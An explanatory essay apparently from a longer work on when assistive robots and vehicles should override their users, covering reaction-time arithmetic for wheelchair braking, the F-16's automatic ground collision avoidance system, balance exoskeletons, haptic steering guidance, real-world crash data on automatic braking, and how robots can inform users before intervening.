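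Users rarely have no time at all. Whether they have enough depends on what they have to do and how prepared they are. Someone with half a second can catch their balance but cannot think about whether to stop for a door. Someone with one second may brake for a hazard they were expecting but fail to brake for one that surprises them.

### From reaction time to distance

A moving robot travels some distance before the brakes engage and some more while it slows down. If v is the speed, t the time until braking begins and a the deceleration, the distance it needs to stop is

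d = v · t + v² / (2a)

Suppose a wheelchair is moving at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, when a door swings open ahead. The chair can brake at 1.5 metres per second squared, so braking takes 0.75 metres whether the user or the chair starts it. A user who needs 1.2 seconds to notice the door and pull back the joystick travels 1.8 metres before braking and stops after 2.55 metres. If the chair's sensors and motors need 0.1 seconds to respond, the chair travels 0.15 metres before braking and stops after 0.90 metres.

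If the door opens more than 2.55 metres away, the user can stop in time, and under Guptasarma and Kennedy's rule the chair should leave the braking to them. Between 0.90 and 2.55 metres, only the chair can prevent contact. Below 0.90 metres, neither the user nor the chair can prevent it, but automatic braking still reduces the impact. If the door opens half a metre away, the chair hits it at about 1.1 metres per second instead of 1.5, with roughly half the energy.

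The braking distance is the same for the user and the robot, so it cancels out of the difference between the two sums. The stretch in which only the robot can help is v · (t_user − t_robot) long, which is 1.65 metres here. Better brakes move this stretch closer to the obstacle but do not shorten it. Higher speed lengthens it, as the following examples show. They use the same two reaction times and assume that a car can brake at 8 metres per second squared.

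| Situation | User stops within | Robot stops within | Stretch in which only the robot can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair in a corridor, 1.5 m/s | 2.55 m | 0.90 m | 1.65 m |
| Wheelchair approaching a table, 0.3 m/s | 0.39 m | 0.06 m | 0.33 m |
| Car in a town, 50 km/h | 28.7 m | 13.4 m | 15.3 m |

The chair could start to brake anywhere in this stretch, from 2.5 metres, where a surprised user would already be too late, down to 0.90 metres. Braking late gives a user who saw the door long ago the chance to stop as planned, since someone who has already decided when to stop does not need 1.2 seconds. But the chair would then have to brake as hard as it can, and could not brake harder if the sensor had misjudged the distance. If it responded at 1.5 metres instead, it would need only a little over half that deceleration. The chair should therefore brake early and gently for hazards that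 appear suddenly, because the user cannot have planned for them, but wait when the user has been approaching a wall for ten seconds.

The user's reaction time also varies. Guptasarma and Kennedy report that Duan and colleagues (2017) found that drivers' response to an impending collision with a cyclist depended on their vigilance, which in turn depended on the direction from which the bicycle came. Duan and colleagues proposed automatic braking with adaptive timing, so that the car could act safely without intruding on the driver's agency. At 50 kilometres per hour, a driver who responds half a second later needs another 7 metres to stop, so the car can brake earlier for that driver without taking away a chance to brake that they could have used. The bicycle's direction is only a rough indicator of vigilance, though, and a driver who happened to be watching the side drivers usually neglect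 would lose the chance to brake first.

### Coming close on purpose

A wheelchair user who wants to eat at a table drives towards it until their knees are under the top. At 0.3 metres per second, a chair that followed only the time test would brake 6 centimetres from the edge, and the user would never get any closer. The chair cannot tell from distance and speed whether the user is approaching the table on purpose or has dozed off.

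The likely harm helps to settle this case. A collision at 0.3 metres per second has only a twenty-fifth of the energy of one at 1.5, so the chair can allow the contact even if it is unsure what the user intends. But the top of a staircase is as dangerous at 0.3 metres per second as at walking pace, perhaps more so, because a slow chair tips over the edge instead of stopping on it. The chair therefore has to recognise what it is approaching as well as measure its speed. The time test establishes that the user can no longer prevent contact, but not whether contact would be harmful or whether the user wants it.

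Pilots deliberately fly towards the ground on every flight to land. Aviation also uses an automatic override on a large scale, so it offers the best evidence of how such a system works in practice.

### The ground collision system of the F-16

The pilot of an F-16 fighter can lose consciousness in a tight turn, become confused about which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long. Any of these can cause an undamaged aircraft to fly into the ground. The US Air Force calls this "controlled flight into terrain", and *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to it. Warnings had saved many lives, but could not help a pilot who was unconscious or disoriented. In 2014 the Air Force began fielding the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which takes over the controls and pulls the aircraft up.

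The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details*, which documents an open-source system of the same kind, explains that the program constantly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began an escape manoeuvre now. The prediction uses the aircraft's speed, bank angle, weight and position, the air density and the wind. Extending the present course would be much simpler, but it would show only whether the aircraft is heading for the ground, not whether it can still escape.

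A fighter needs only one manoeuvre. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the F-16 rolls its wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. Light aircraft climb poorly but can turn tightly, so the open-source version predicts three climbing paths, one straight ahead, one turning left and one turning right.

The program then looks up the height of the ground along each path in a stored map. Because the aircraft's position and the prediction are both inexact, the program takes the highest point within a circle around each predicted position and adds a vertical buffer of a couple of hundred feet. The buffer also allows for errors in the map and for the height the aircraft loses while the computer is still calculating. A path that dips below this combined height no longer counts as an escape. The program does not intervene as long as one path remains clear. When the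 last path also dips below that height, the autopilot flies it.

This corresponds to the wheelchair that brakes at 0.90 metres, with the climb in place of the braking distance. LeClair and colleagues explain that the system must wait as long as possible to avoid interfering with normal flying. An attentive pilot would usually have pulled up by then, so the lack of a response is a sign that something is wrong. Some pilots could still recover slightly after the point that Lockheed Martin describes as the last instant. In one of the company's examples, a student pilot regained consciousness during the automatic recovery and pulled harder than the system had.

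Before it issues a command, the program checks whether the instrument that measures the aircraft's attitude is faulty and whether the aircraft is landing. Either condition rules out a manoeuvre. With a faulty instrument, a pull-up might steer the aircraft into the ground, and during a landing the pilot wants to approach the ground. The landing check solves the problem of the wheelchair at the table, but it is easier for an aircraft because runways stay in the same place, while a wheelchair user may want to approach any table, shelf or person in the room.

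### How little time is too little for a pilot

For civilian aircraft, LeClair and colleagues propose to base the moment of takeover on the *available reaction time*, the time a pilot has left to recognise the danger and begin a recovery that still clears the ground. The same quantity for the wheelchair follows from rearranging the formula for stopping distance:

t_available = (d − v² / (2a)) / v

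At 1.5 metres from the door, the user has half a second to respond. That is ample time for the chair, but too little for a user who needs 1.2 seconds.

LeClair and colleagues start with figures from US Air Force test flying, where crews treat dives that leave more than 8 seconds to respond as routine, less than 4 as medium risk and less than 2.5 as high risk. Below 1.5 seconds, they require a well-tested, trusted automatic recovery system. These crews are alert and have planned the dive. For a civilian pilot who is unaware and disoriented, LeClair and colleagues consider a takeover acceptable with 4 to 10 seconds left. They base this on a test programme of only 53 flights and concede that nobody has statistically validated the crash probabilities attached to the Air Force's risk levels.

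Ten seconds is much more than an alert pilot needs. The autopilot takes over this early partly because civilian autopilots generally command less than 2 g, so they have to start sooner than a fighter does. It also takes over early because this pilot does not know about the danger. Too little time remains to supply that information, so neither of Guptasarma and Kennedy's criteria is met.

LeClair and colleagues argue that such a system need not be perfect, because the aircraft is already in danger when it acts, and that it must only do better than an average pilot would from that point. Their one-sentence summary of this requirement mistakenly compares the system's chance of success with the pilot's chance of a crash, a standard that even a very poor system would meet. Their worked example shows what they meant. If 1 in 1,000 such situations would end in a crash with the pilot in control,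 the system must fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000.

In the example, 999 of the 1,000 pilots would have recovered without help, so a standard that compares the system with an average pilot would allow takeovers well before the pilot runs out of time. That standard sets a minimum for the quality of the override and cannot replace the time test. LeClair and colleagues also call for a much lower rate of failures that create a danger where there was none. A system that sometimes fails to save a doomed aircraft can still be worth having, but flying a safe aircraft into a hill kills someone who needed no help. Their report is a proposal, not FAA policy.

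### Needless interventions come second

The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* ranks the requirements for these systems, with doing no harm first, not interfering second and avoiding collisions third. The program does nothing unless it can establish that the danger is real and that a pull-up would make the flight safer. The F-16's system follows the same order of requirements.

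Avoiding needless pull-ups ranks above preventing collisions because pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering with normal flying, and then it protects nobody. Genuine emergencies are so rare that most pilots will never need the system, so they judge it by how often it bothers them. LeClair and colleagues report that operators of light aircraft often ignore or disable existing warning systems because of false alarms. Failing to prevent a collision can kill, so it is usually far worse than a needless pull-up, which tends only to annoy pilots but can also distract or disorient them.

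The ranking is close to Guptasarma and Kennedy's default of obeying the user, but the reasons differ. Guptasarma and Kennedy want the user to remain the one who acts, whereas the aviation engineers would let the aircraft take over more often if pilots tolerated it. The difference matters for a wheelchair, because its user may be unable to reach the off switch or may depend on a carer to change the settings. If the only reason to avoid needless stops is to keep users from disabling the system, that reason doesn't apply to a user who can't disable it.

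### The record so far

The development tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to the Air Combat Command. By 2016 the Air Force had installed the system on more than 600 F-16s and credited it with four saves. After another save in July 2020, the Air Force Research Laboratory counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, and a later page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives the highest figures, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, from JNS, reports that the company repeated these numbers when it announced the Israeli contract.

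The FAA VAIL Project adds that the F-16 had no crashes of this kind in the more than eight years since the system was installed. The Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system, according to the Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (May 2026).

Each save depends on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is easy when the pilot was unconscious, as the student was, and harder when the pilot was awake and might have pulled up a moment later. The totals also leave out how often the system took over from a pilot who had the aircraft under control. They are good evidence that the system prevents crashes, but they don't show how well it meets its second requirement.

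Taiwan had two F-16 incidents before it installed the system. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a pilot lost consciousness and the aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before repeated radio calls from another pilot woke them. The aircraft had no automatic system to recover it, but it was still high enough for a warning to work. A month later, another Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea. A former F-16 instructor cautioned against blaming the missing system, because it relies on data from the aircraft's mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed. An override can fail when the sensors or computers it shares with the rest of the machine fail.

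### Should the pilot have an off switch?

LeClair and colleagues require the system to work without any action by the pilot, who may be unconscious. But they also require that the pilot be able to disconnect it and take control immediately, because the system may take over when it shouldn't. The F-16's version also has a pilot override.

A pilot may want to disable the system for a whole flight rather than stop a single mistaken manoeuvre. The case for allowing this is strongest in low flying through mountains, which LeClair and colleagues describe as especially challenging for an autopilot with little power to manoeuvre. A pilot who expects a needless takeover in every valley has a good reason to switch the system off. The case against is that pilots can't predict when they will need it, because disorientation comes without warning. A pilot who disables the system in a valley and forgets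 to turn it back on has no protection if they become disoriented in cloud an hour later.

Removing the switch would protect that pilot but leave everyone else without a remedy when the map or a sensor is wrong. It would be better to let the pilot stop any manoeuvre at once and disable the system for a limited period, after which it would turn back on automatically. Soft paternalism would also allow a switch that disables the system permanently for a pilot flying alone over empty country, because that pilot risks only their own life and not the lives of passengers or people on the ground, who have not accepted the risk.

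Pilots can also rely on the system too much. A test director quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory warned them not to use it "as a crutch" and to fly as if it were not there. The advice is sound but hard to follow when a pilot knows the aircraft will pull up by itself. A wheelchair user whose chair has stopped at every staircase for a year may find it just as hard to drive as if it would not stop.

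### Speed and strength in a balance exoskeleton

The F-16 takes over from a pilot who is doing nothing, whereas an exoskeleton that helps its wearer stay upright acts while the wearer's body is already responding, so it can help or hinder that response.

Beck and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Kim and colleagues, showed that a powered ankle exoskeleton improves balance only if it pushes before the body's own response, at least in healthy young adults. In steady walking, however, a push saves the most energy when it comes about 100 milliseconds after the wearer's own effort. A designer who used the walking settings for fall prevention would therefore deliver the help too late.

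Kim and colleagues then varied the strength of the push. Their ten participants wore motorised boots and tried to keep their balance, without stepping, as the platform slid 15 centimetres backwards. Sensors in the boots detected the slide, and the push on the ankle peaked 50 milliseconds later and ended after 200. The push was therefore strongest before the body's first correction at about 107 milliseconds.

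A push of 15 newton metres reduced the peak displacement of the body's centre of mass by 7 ± 3 per cent, from 11.1 to 10.3 centimetres, and it helped all ten participants. A push of 30 newton metres, the most the boots could deliver, reduced it by 9 ± 11 per cent. This difference was not statistically significant because the participants' results varied so much. Five participants did better with the stronger push than with the weaker one, two did worse and three did about the same.

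The study had only ten participants, so the average effect of the stronger push remains uncertain, and the lack of statistical significance does not prove that the push was useless. The variation between participants is more informative than the average, because a setting that helps most people can bring others closer to a fall. Participants who were better at walking along a narrow beam tended to benefit less from the stronger push, perhaps because it disturbed a response that already worked well, although this link also fell short of significance (p = 0.06). People might benefit more from the stronger push with practice. Kim and colleagues mixed the strengths at random, so nobody could get used to one, and they cite earlier work in which stronger help improved balance when it stayed the same from trial to trial.

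An exoskeleton can also take over some of the user's work without changing how much they sway. Emmens, van Asseldonk and van der Kooij (2018), in *Effects of a powered ankle-foot orthosis on perturbed standing balance*, pushed ten healthy people forward at the hips while a motorised ankle brace counteracted their sway. The participants swayed about as much as they did when the brace gave no support, but the turning force from their own ankles fell by 29 per cent. This was only partly a saving in effort, because activity in one calf muscle fell by 8 per cent while activity in the muscle at the front of the shin, which pulls the other way, rose by 47 per cent.

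These experiments measured swaying in healthy people who knew that a push was coming, so they cannot show that an exoskeleton prevents falls in the people most likely to fall. They do show that the time test is incomplete, because a robot that acts faster than its user can decide may still be slower than the user's reflexes, and then it interferes with a response already under way. For balance, the relevant reaction time is about a tenth of a second, and the right strength depends on how good the wearer's own response is. The wearer's presumed wish to stay upright does not determine how hard the boots should push.

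### Movements faster than a decision

The tremor filter of a surgical robot works on the same short time scale, but continuously. Guptasarma and Kennedy call it standard in such robots and say a tremor can do particular damage in the brain and the eye. A hand normally trembles about ten times a second. A surgeon trying to correct each swing deliberately would need at least two tenths of a second to respond, and by then the hand would have gone back and forth twice. The correction would come at the wrong moment and might make the movement worse.

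A program can reduce a surgeon's hand tremor by passing on the slow part of the signal and suppressing the fast part, because deliberate movements during delicate work are mostly slower than the tremor. However, this filter may also dampen a fast movement the surgeon intends, such as pulling back when the patient moves. It therefore has to suit the task, even though what the surgeon wants is clear.

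Osborn and colleagues (2018) built a pain reflex into a prosthetic hand. Its artificial skin distinguished harmless from painful contact, and the hand released a sharp object by itself. They also let an amputee feel the difference through electrical stimulation of the nerves. The release resembles a natural pain reflex, but its justification is weaker because a sharp edge cannot wound an artificial hand, though it may damage the device or hurt someone else whom the hand touches next. A user may also prefer the prosthesis for holding a hot pan or a thorny branch because it feels no pain, and an automatic release would take away one of the few advantages it has over a natural hand. The user should be able to turn off such a reflex, and they would still feel the contact because the nerve stimulation does not depend on it.

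The last approach moves the user instead of the machine. *Preemptive Action* (Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes, 2019) used electrical stimulation to contract people's muscles shortly before they would have responded to a visual signal on their own. When the stimulation came about 160 milliseconds after the signal, they reacted about 80 milliseconds faster and still largely felt that they had started the movement. Earlier stimulation sped up reactions more but weakened that feeling.

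The stimulation gains little on the time test. It saves a wheelchair user 12 centimetres at 1.5 metres per second and a driver about a metre at 50 kilometres per hour, whereas automatic braking in the earlier examples saves 1.65 and 15.3 metres. Its advantage is that the user keeps the sense of agency, which an automatic brake may weaken. But the participants wanted to make the movement that the stimulation produced. If a driver had seen the signal and was about to hold back, the same pulse would still press the pedal, and at such short intervals the driver might not be sure whether they had pressed it themselves.

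## When the user has time but lacks information

Many dangers leave a robot's user several seconds to respond, if the user knows about them. In these cases, Guptasarma and Kennedy want the robot to supply the missing information and make the safe action easy, while leaving the user free to do something else. The robot can warn the user, push back against the user's hand, or require a firmer command before it moves towards an obstacle. A warning is the easiest of these to ignore, while a user who is too weak to give the firmer command cannot move the robot towards the obstacle at all.

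### Warnings

A warning leaves the user in full control, but it works only if they notice it, understand it and act on it in time. More detail makes a warning easier to understand but also slower. Suppose a wheelchair reverses at half a metre per second towards a step that its sensors detect from 1.5 metres away. At a normal speaking rate of 150 words a minute, the sentence "There is a step fifteen centimetres high behind you" takes 3.6 seconds, but the chair reaches the edge after 3 seconds. The single word "step" takes 0.4 seconds. If the surprised user needs another 1.2 seconds to respond, the chair has travelled 80 centimetres and still has room to brake. The chair should therefore say "step" first and display the height once it has stopped.

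*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor et al., 2026) collects 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and research papers. One, from US federal regulations, is that alerts must reach the operator through at least two senses. This suits augmentative robots, whose users often have their eyes or hands busy. Someone pouring tea with a prosthetic hand will probably miss a small light on the wrist but notice a vibration. Another requirement, from the FAA, is that warnings of a coming failure should account for how long the user needs to adjust.

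An early warning is more likely to be unnecessary than a late one. The F-16's collision system can wait until the last moment because it flies the recovery itself, but a warning has to come early enough for a person to respond. At that point, many apparent dangers would still pass on their own, for instance because the user was going to turn anyway.

### Force on the control

Abbink's *Haptic Shared Control* describes a method in which a program applies forces to the steering wheel, pedal or joystick that the user is using. The user feels which way the program is pushing and can give way, relax or resist. In 2008, Nissan began selling a version, an accelerator pedal that uses force to signal the distance to the car ahead. A driver who wants to close the gap can press harder.

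In a simple version for steering, the force grows with the disagreement between driver and program:

T = k · (x_program − x)

T is the turning force on the wheel, x its current angle, x_program the program's target angle, and k the stiffness. If k is 0.1 newton metres per degree and the two angles differ by 20 degrees, the wheel pushes with 2 newton metres, which most drivers can easily resist. With five times the stiffness, it pushes with 10 newton metres, which takes real effort to resist. So the same device can give a gentle hint or come close to an override, depending on the stiffness and the driver's strength.

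The program also needs to leave the choice to the user when several options are safe. A driver may be able to pass an obstacle straight ahead on either side, but a program designed to follow a single path pulls the wheel toward that path. Abbink describes a design that instead reduces the stiffness, so that the wheel turns easily to the left or right. In extreme cases the stiffness becomes negative, and the wheel tends to move away from the centre. It then helps the driver turn to either side, but the driver has to hold it firmly to go straight. This is very close to what Guptasarma and Kennedy ask for, since both safe actions become easy and the unsafe one remains possible.

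Abbink reports a driving-simulator study in which an obstacle appeared 1.4 seconds ahead. Drivers hit the obstacle in 21.2 per cent of cases without guidance and in 15.2 per cent with guidance. The benefit may be due to chance, since these percentages would fit seven and five collisions in 33 trials each. When the guidance was faulty, drivers hit the obstacle in 64.7 per cent of cases, although they could have overruled the guidance. Being able to push through the force evidently does not protect people enough from faulty guidance, at least when they have so little time to recognise the fault. The experiment does not show how drivers would respond to the same fault with ten seconds to spare.

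Guidance can also weaken the user's own driving. In another experiment that Abbink describes, 32 drivers tried to stay in the centre of a lane, once without help and once with each of four kinds of guidance. The experimenters switched the guidance off partway through. Two kinds intervened only when the car strayed about half a metre from the centre, and the other two pushed continuously. Continuous guidance kept the car closer to the centre than driving unaided and lowered the drivers' workload. But after the shutdown, drivers strayed significantly further if they had been using strong continuous guidance than if they had been driving unaided or with occasional guidance. A wheelchair that users drive every day should therefore probably push back only when they approach a hazard, even if constant guidance would make their path smoother.

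### A joystick that needs a firmer push

For a prosthesis or a joystick-controlled arm that can perceive obstacles, Guptasarma and Kennedy suggest raising the signal strength required to move towards one. They give no numbers, but in open space an arm's gripper might move as soon as the user tilts the joystick by 10 per cent of its range. Near a wall, moving towards the wall would take 40 per cent, while every other direction would still take 10. An accidental tilt of 25 per cent towards the wall would then not move the gripper, but a deliberate push to 60 per cent to press a light switch would.

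The designer also has to decide how fast it should move beyond the threshold. One option is to let the speed rise evenly from zero at the threshold to its maximum at full tilt:

v = v_max · (x − θ) / (1 − θ)

Here x is the tilt and θ is the threshold. A tilt of 60 per cent gives 56 per cent of the top speed in open space but only 33 per cent near the wall, so the raised threshold also slows deliberate movements. If the designer keeps the open-space speeds instead, the gripper stays still until the tilt reaches 40 per cent, then jumps to a third of its top speed right beside the wall. The slower version is safer, and most users would probably want to move slowly there anyway.

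Diagonal movements are harder to get right. When the user pushes to 60 per cent at an angle φ to the wall, the part of the tilt that points towards the wall is 0.6 · sin φ, which reaches 0.4 only at about 42 degrees. At smaller angles, the gripper slides along the wall without getting closer. That suits someone wiping a shelf, but someone who wants to approach the wall gradually has to steer towards it much more steeply than they intended.

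Ignoring a deliberate tilt of 30 per cent is already a small override, because the arm stays still despite the user's command. A user with strong hands can reverse it immediately by pushing harder, which in effect confirms the command. A user with a muscle disease who can tilt the joystick only to 35 per cent cannot do this, and can no longer reach lift buttons or light switches. Many users will fall between these two. Someone who can tilt the joystick to 45 per cent in the morning moves the gripper at 8 per cent of its top speed, and by evening may be too tired to move it at all.

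One remedy is to set the threshold as a percentage of each user's own range. For a user who can reach 35 per cent, a threshold of 40 per cent of that range is a tilt of 14 per cent. But this fails if the user also has a tremor, because an involuntary jerk may then be as large as a deliberate push, so no threshold can separate them. The program could instead require the user to hold the direction steady for a second, or to confirm it with a second switch or a spoken word. It should also show that it has raised the threshold, or the user may think the joystick is broken. Guptasarma and Kennedy cite an experiment in which feedback about a person's own muscle signal improved their control of a prosthesis, and a similar display could show users how much harder they need to push.

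In a small flat, the arm is near a wall or cupboard most of the time. A user who has to push firmly for almost every movement will soon do so out of habit, and a firm push will no longer show that they have noticed the wall. The raised threshold should therefore apply only to obstacles that the arm could damage or that could hurt someone.

### Warnings compared with automatic braking

A preference for informing the user makes sense only if informed users usually respond. Cars allow a large test of this because manufacturers sold some with only a collision warning and others with automatic braking as well. PARTS, a partnership of car manufacturers and the US government, combines data on cars' equipment with police crash reports. *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, by Aukema, Berman and colleagues, uses PARTS data to study 2.4 million vehicles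 involved in crashes in 13 US states.

They had no reliable record of how far each car had travelled, so they used cars that another driver had hit from behind as a measure of exposure to traffic. A collision warning should hardly affect how often that happens. They then compared how often cars with and without the equipment hit the car in front:

reduction = 1 − (S_e / C_e) / (S_u / C_u)

S is the number of cars that struck another car from behind, C is the number that were struck from behind, and e and u stand for equipped and unequipped cars. If unequipped cars strike and are struck equally often, while equipped cars strike 51 times for every 100 times they are struck, the reduction is 49 per cent. The calculation also adjusts for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the model year.

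Two later PARTS reports extended the data to 16 states and model year 2023. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) has no separate group for cars with only a collision warning, because too few newer models lack automatic braking. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) also covers injuries. The table gives the reduction in all crashes of the relevant type, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for some of the estimates.

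| Equipment | Type of crash | Aukema and colleagues, model years 2015–2020 | PARTS, model years 2015–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warning only | Hitting the car in front | 16% (13–20) | No separate group |
| Collision warning and automatic braking | Hitting the car in front | 49% (48–50) | 49.1% (48.5–49.7) |
| Lane departure warning only | Leaving the road | No significant effect | No significant effect |
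| Lane departure warning and lane keeping | Leaving the road | 8% (5–12) | 5.3% |

The combination prevents about three times as many rear-end crashes as the warning alone. It also seems to be improving, since the reduction in these crashes rose from 46 per cent for model years 2015–2017 to 52 per cent for 2021–2023. For crashes with at least moderate injuries, the reduction was 55.3 per cent over the whole period.

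These comparisons are of cars on the road, not experiments, so several things could distort them. The data show what equipment a car had when it left the factory, but not whether it was switched on. Careful drivers may be more likely to buy safety equipment, and they would hit fewer cars even without it. Newer cars also have fewer crashes for other reasons, which PARTS corrects for in model years from 2020 on. If automatic braking caused other drivers to run into the car from behind, the method would overstate the benefit of the braking, although PARTS cites comparisons based on distance driven to support it.

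A study of the Nissan Rogue by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety shows that such comparisons can mislead. Rogues with partial automation had 62 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance systems. But the apparent benefit of the automation was no greater on the high-speed roads where drivers are most likely to use it, so something else probably explains part of the difference.

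Figures from insurance claims are much lower. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a study of Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023, whose automatic braking includes a collision warning. According to Roads & Bridges' *Which Driver Assistance Features Are Actually Reducing Crashes?*, the basic system reduced claims for damage to other people's property by 13 per cent and claims for injuries to other people by 9 per cent. These figures are consistent with the 49 per cent because the claims also cover many crashes that braking for a car ahead cannot prevent. The claims figures do not separate the effect of the warning from that of the braking.

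None of these distortions seems likely to explain the whole gap between 16 and 49 per cent. If the groups are comparable, about two thirds of the rear-end crashes that the combined system prevents would still happen with the warning alone. That is a strong argument against a car that only informs its driver, but a much weaker one against informing the driver first, because the police reports do not separate drivers who had three seconds left from those who had half a second. The combined system can warn a driver who has time and brake when that time runs out, as Guptasarma and Kennedy's rule requires.

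The results for lane systems give even less support for informing the driver, since the warning alone had no measurable effect. Many drivers may have switched it off or been too tired or drunk to respond. But lane keeping, which steers the car, prevented only about one in twenty of these crashes, so acting for the driver is not always much more effective than warning them.

Automatic braking rarely stops drivers from doing what they want, because hardly any driver wants to hit the car in front. But a person using a robot arm often wants to touch the object that the program classifies as an obstacle. Needless interventions therefore hinder that person more than they hinder a driver, and the crash figures are a poor guide to how often the arm should stop.

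### When the information cannot reach the user

A robot sometimes cannot give the user the relevant facts, even when there is plenty of time. A user with poor sight may be unable to read a display, and one with severe dementia may hear a warning without understanding it. A robot can also detect a danger it cannot identify, for example when its wheels begin to slip for no apparent reason.

Guide dogs offer a well-tested answer to this problem. The handler decides where to go and when to cross the road, but the dog cannot explain that a quiet electric car is approaching. Trainers therefore teach it to refuse unsafe commands, which is known as *intelligent disobedience*. If the handler says "forward" when a car is coming, the dog stands still or blocks the way. The handler then knows that something is wrong, though not what, and can listen, feel ahead with a foot or ask a passer-by.

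*The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) proposed a robotic guide dog as a test case for robots that care for people, because it would have to obey its handler but refuse unsafe commands. Mirsky's 2025 mediation procedure develops the same idea.

Like the dog, a wheelchair could stop and let its user choose a new route. Unlike the dog, it can often give a reason, even one as simple as "wheels slipping". A handler who disagrees with the dog can let go of the harness and walk on, but a wheelchair user cannot leave the chair behind, so the user must instead be able to release a stopped chair by repeating the command. If the user cannot understand the danger, a repeated command would not be evidence of an informed choice, and the chair should call for someone who can help.

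The comparison with a guide dog is less convincing for a prosthetic hand. Handlers expect a guide dog to have a will of its own, and a good dog earns trust partly by refusing commands. A prosthetic hand is supposed to feel like part of the wearer's body, so one that doesn't close on command feels broken. A vibration or brief resistance would fit that experience better.

### Telling users that the robot can override them

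Users also need information about the robot itself. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, writes that if a robot can override a person's instruction, the person should know that it can, and when and why it might. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX lacked this information because Boeing had omitted from their training an automatic system that could push the plane's nose down.

Lyons suggests that training and the robot's interface can both provide this information. Training suits the general facts. For example, a new wheelchair user could drive towards a staircase with an instructor present, feel the chair stop and practise releasing it. The interface can show when an override is close, for instance by marking on a screen where the chair will stop. This helps the user predict the stop and gives them a chance to object while the chair is still moving normally.

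Users should also know when the robot will *not* intervene. A user who has seen the chair stop at every wall may expect it to stop at glass doors too, even if its sensors cannot detect them. In a similar example from Lyons, a search robot should disclose that its sensors are less reliable in mountains. Of the 361 requirements that Mavridou and colleagues collected, 35 concern the visibility of the robot's current state and 10 concern notice of a change in its operating mode. Only 3 concern a decision aid's duty to announce its limits. The five experts they interviewed also questioned the assumption that the human always controls the robot, since the robot may temporarily have to take precedence in cases of error, uncertainty or time pressure. Users need to know about this beforehand to plan for it.

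Some experimental evidence suggests that users benefit from knowing what a robot is about to do. In the grocery and recycling experiment by Belsare and colleagues, disclosing the program's guess helped the program match participants' real goals, but trust depended more on how the guess was presented. Only a single box around the most likely object raised trust significantly compared with assistance that gave no information. It did so only in the cluttered sorting task, where trust rose from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale.

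Belsare and colleagues inferred the number of corrections from how often the program changed its guess, reasoning that only the participant's steering could have caused the change. They leave tests with people who have motor impairments to future work. Their displays showed which object the arm would help the participant reach, but not when it would refuse a command, so the study supports advance notice of an override only by analogy.

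Aharony, Krakovski and Edan (2023), in *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer*, tested giving advance information to adults aged 75 to 85 who exercised with a robot. Participants rated the robot as more useful and easier to use when it explained the whole session and its expected results at the start. But that version also adapted the number of repetitions to each person's performance, so the explanation may not have caused the higher ratings.

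### When less information serves the user better

Guptasarma and Kennedy allow a robot to withhold feedback that would harm the user's well-being or performance, such as painful pressure from a prosthetic hand. Suppose the hand can grip with 100 newtons, but the cuff that conveys the pressure to the user's arm becomes painful at 10. If the cuff scales every force to a tenth, a 1-newton grip on a paper cup becomes 0.1 newtons on the arm, which the user may not feel. If the cuff instead reproduces forces exactly up to 10 newtons and stays at 10 for stronger grips, the user can feel the cup but cannot distinguish a firm handshake from a crushing one. A separate vibration for strong grips would warn the user without causing pain.

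Information can also overload a user who has to keep steering. In the experiment by Belsare and colleagues, nobody in the shelving task and only 8 per cent in the sorting task preferred a voice that listed the main candidates with their probabilities. One participant found it "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all". Users can choose when to glance at a screen, but they can't choose when to hear speech, and the program's prediction may change before the sentence ends. A single spoken word worked better for some participants because they could keep their eyes on the arm. Guptasarma and Kennedy suggest that the best choice of sound, sight or touch depends on whether a task requires concentrated or divided attention.

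False alarms are a problem even with a fairly accurate detector, because real dangers are rare. Suppose a wheelchair passes 200 harmless obstacles a day and its program wrongly reports 5 per cent of them as dangerous. If the user meets one real danger a week, they hear 70 false alarms for every true one. They will probably learn to ignore the sound, even when the danger is real.

Making the program less sensitive reduces false alarms but may also suppress an important warning. It is better to set the sensitivity according to the possible harm. A wheelchair can stay silent about door frames, where a collision would at most scrape some paint, and still warn of every staircase. Guptasarma and Kennedy report that users differ in how much help they want from a wheelchair or robot arm, so users should be able to choose the sensitivity themselves. Someone who has turned off the warnings about door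 frames is more likely to pay attention to a warning about a staircase.

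## How a robot computes an override, and how it goes wrong

A wheelchair that slows down before a wall must replace its user's command with a different one many times a second. Engineers mostly use one of two methods to compute the new command. Blending combines the user's command with one from the robot's own program. A safety filter changes the user's command only if it would lead to an unsafe state, and then as little as possible. Both methods depend on sensor measurements, and an override computed correctly from a false measurement can kill people, as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed.

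### Blending two commands

In blending, the motors receive a weighted average:

u = (1 − α) · u_user + α · u_robot

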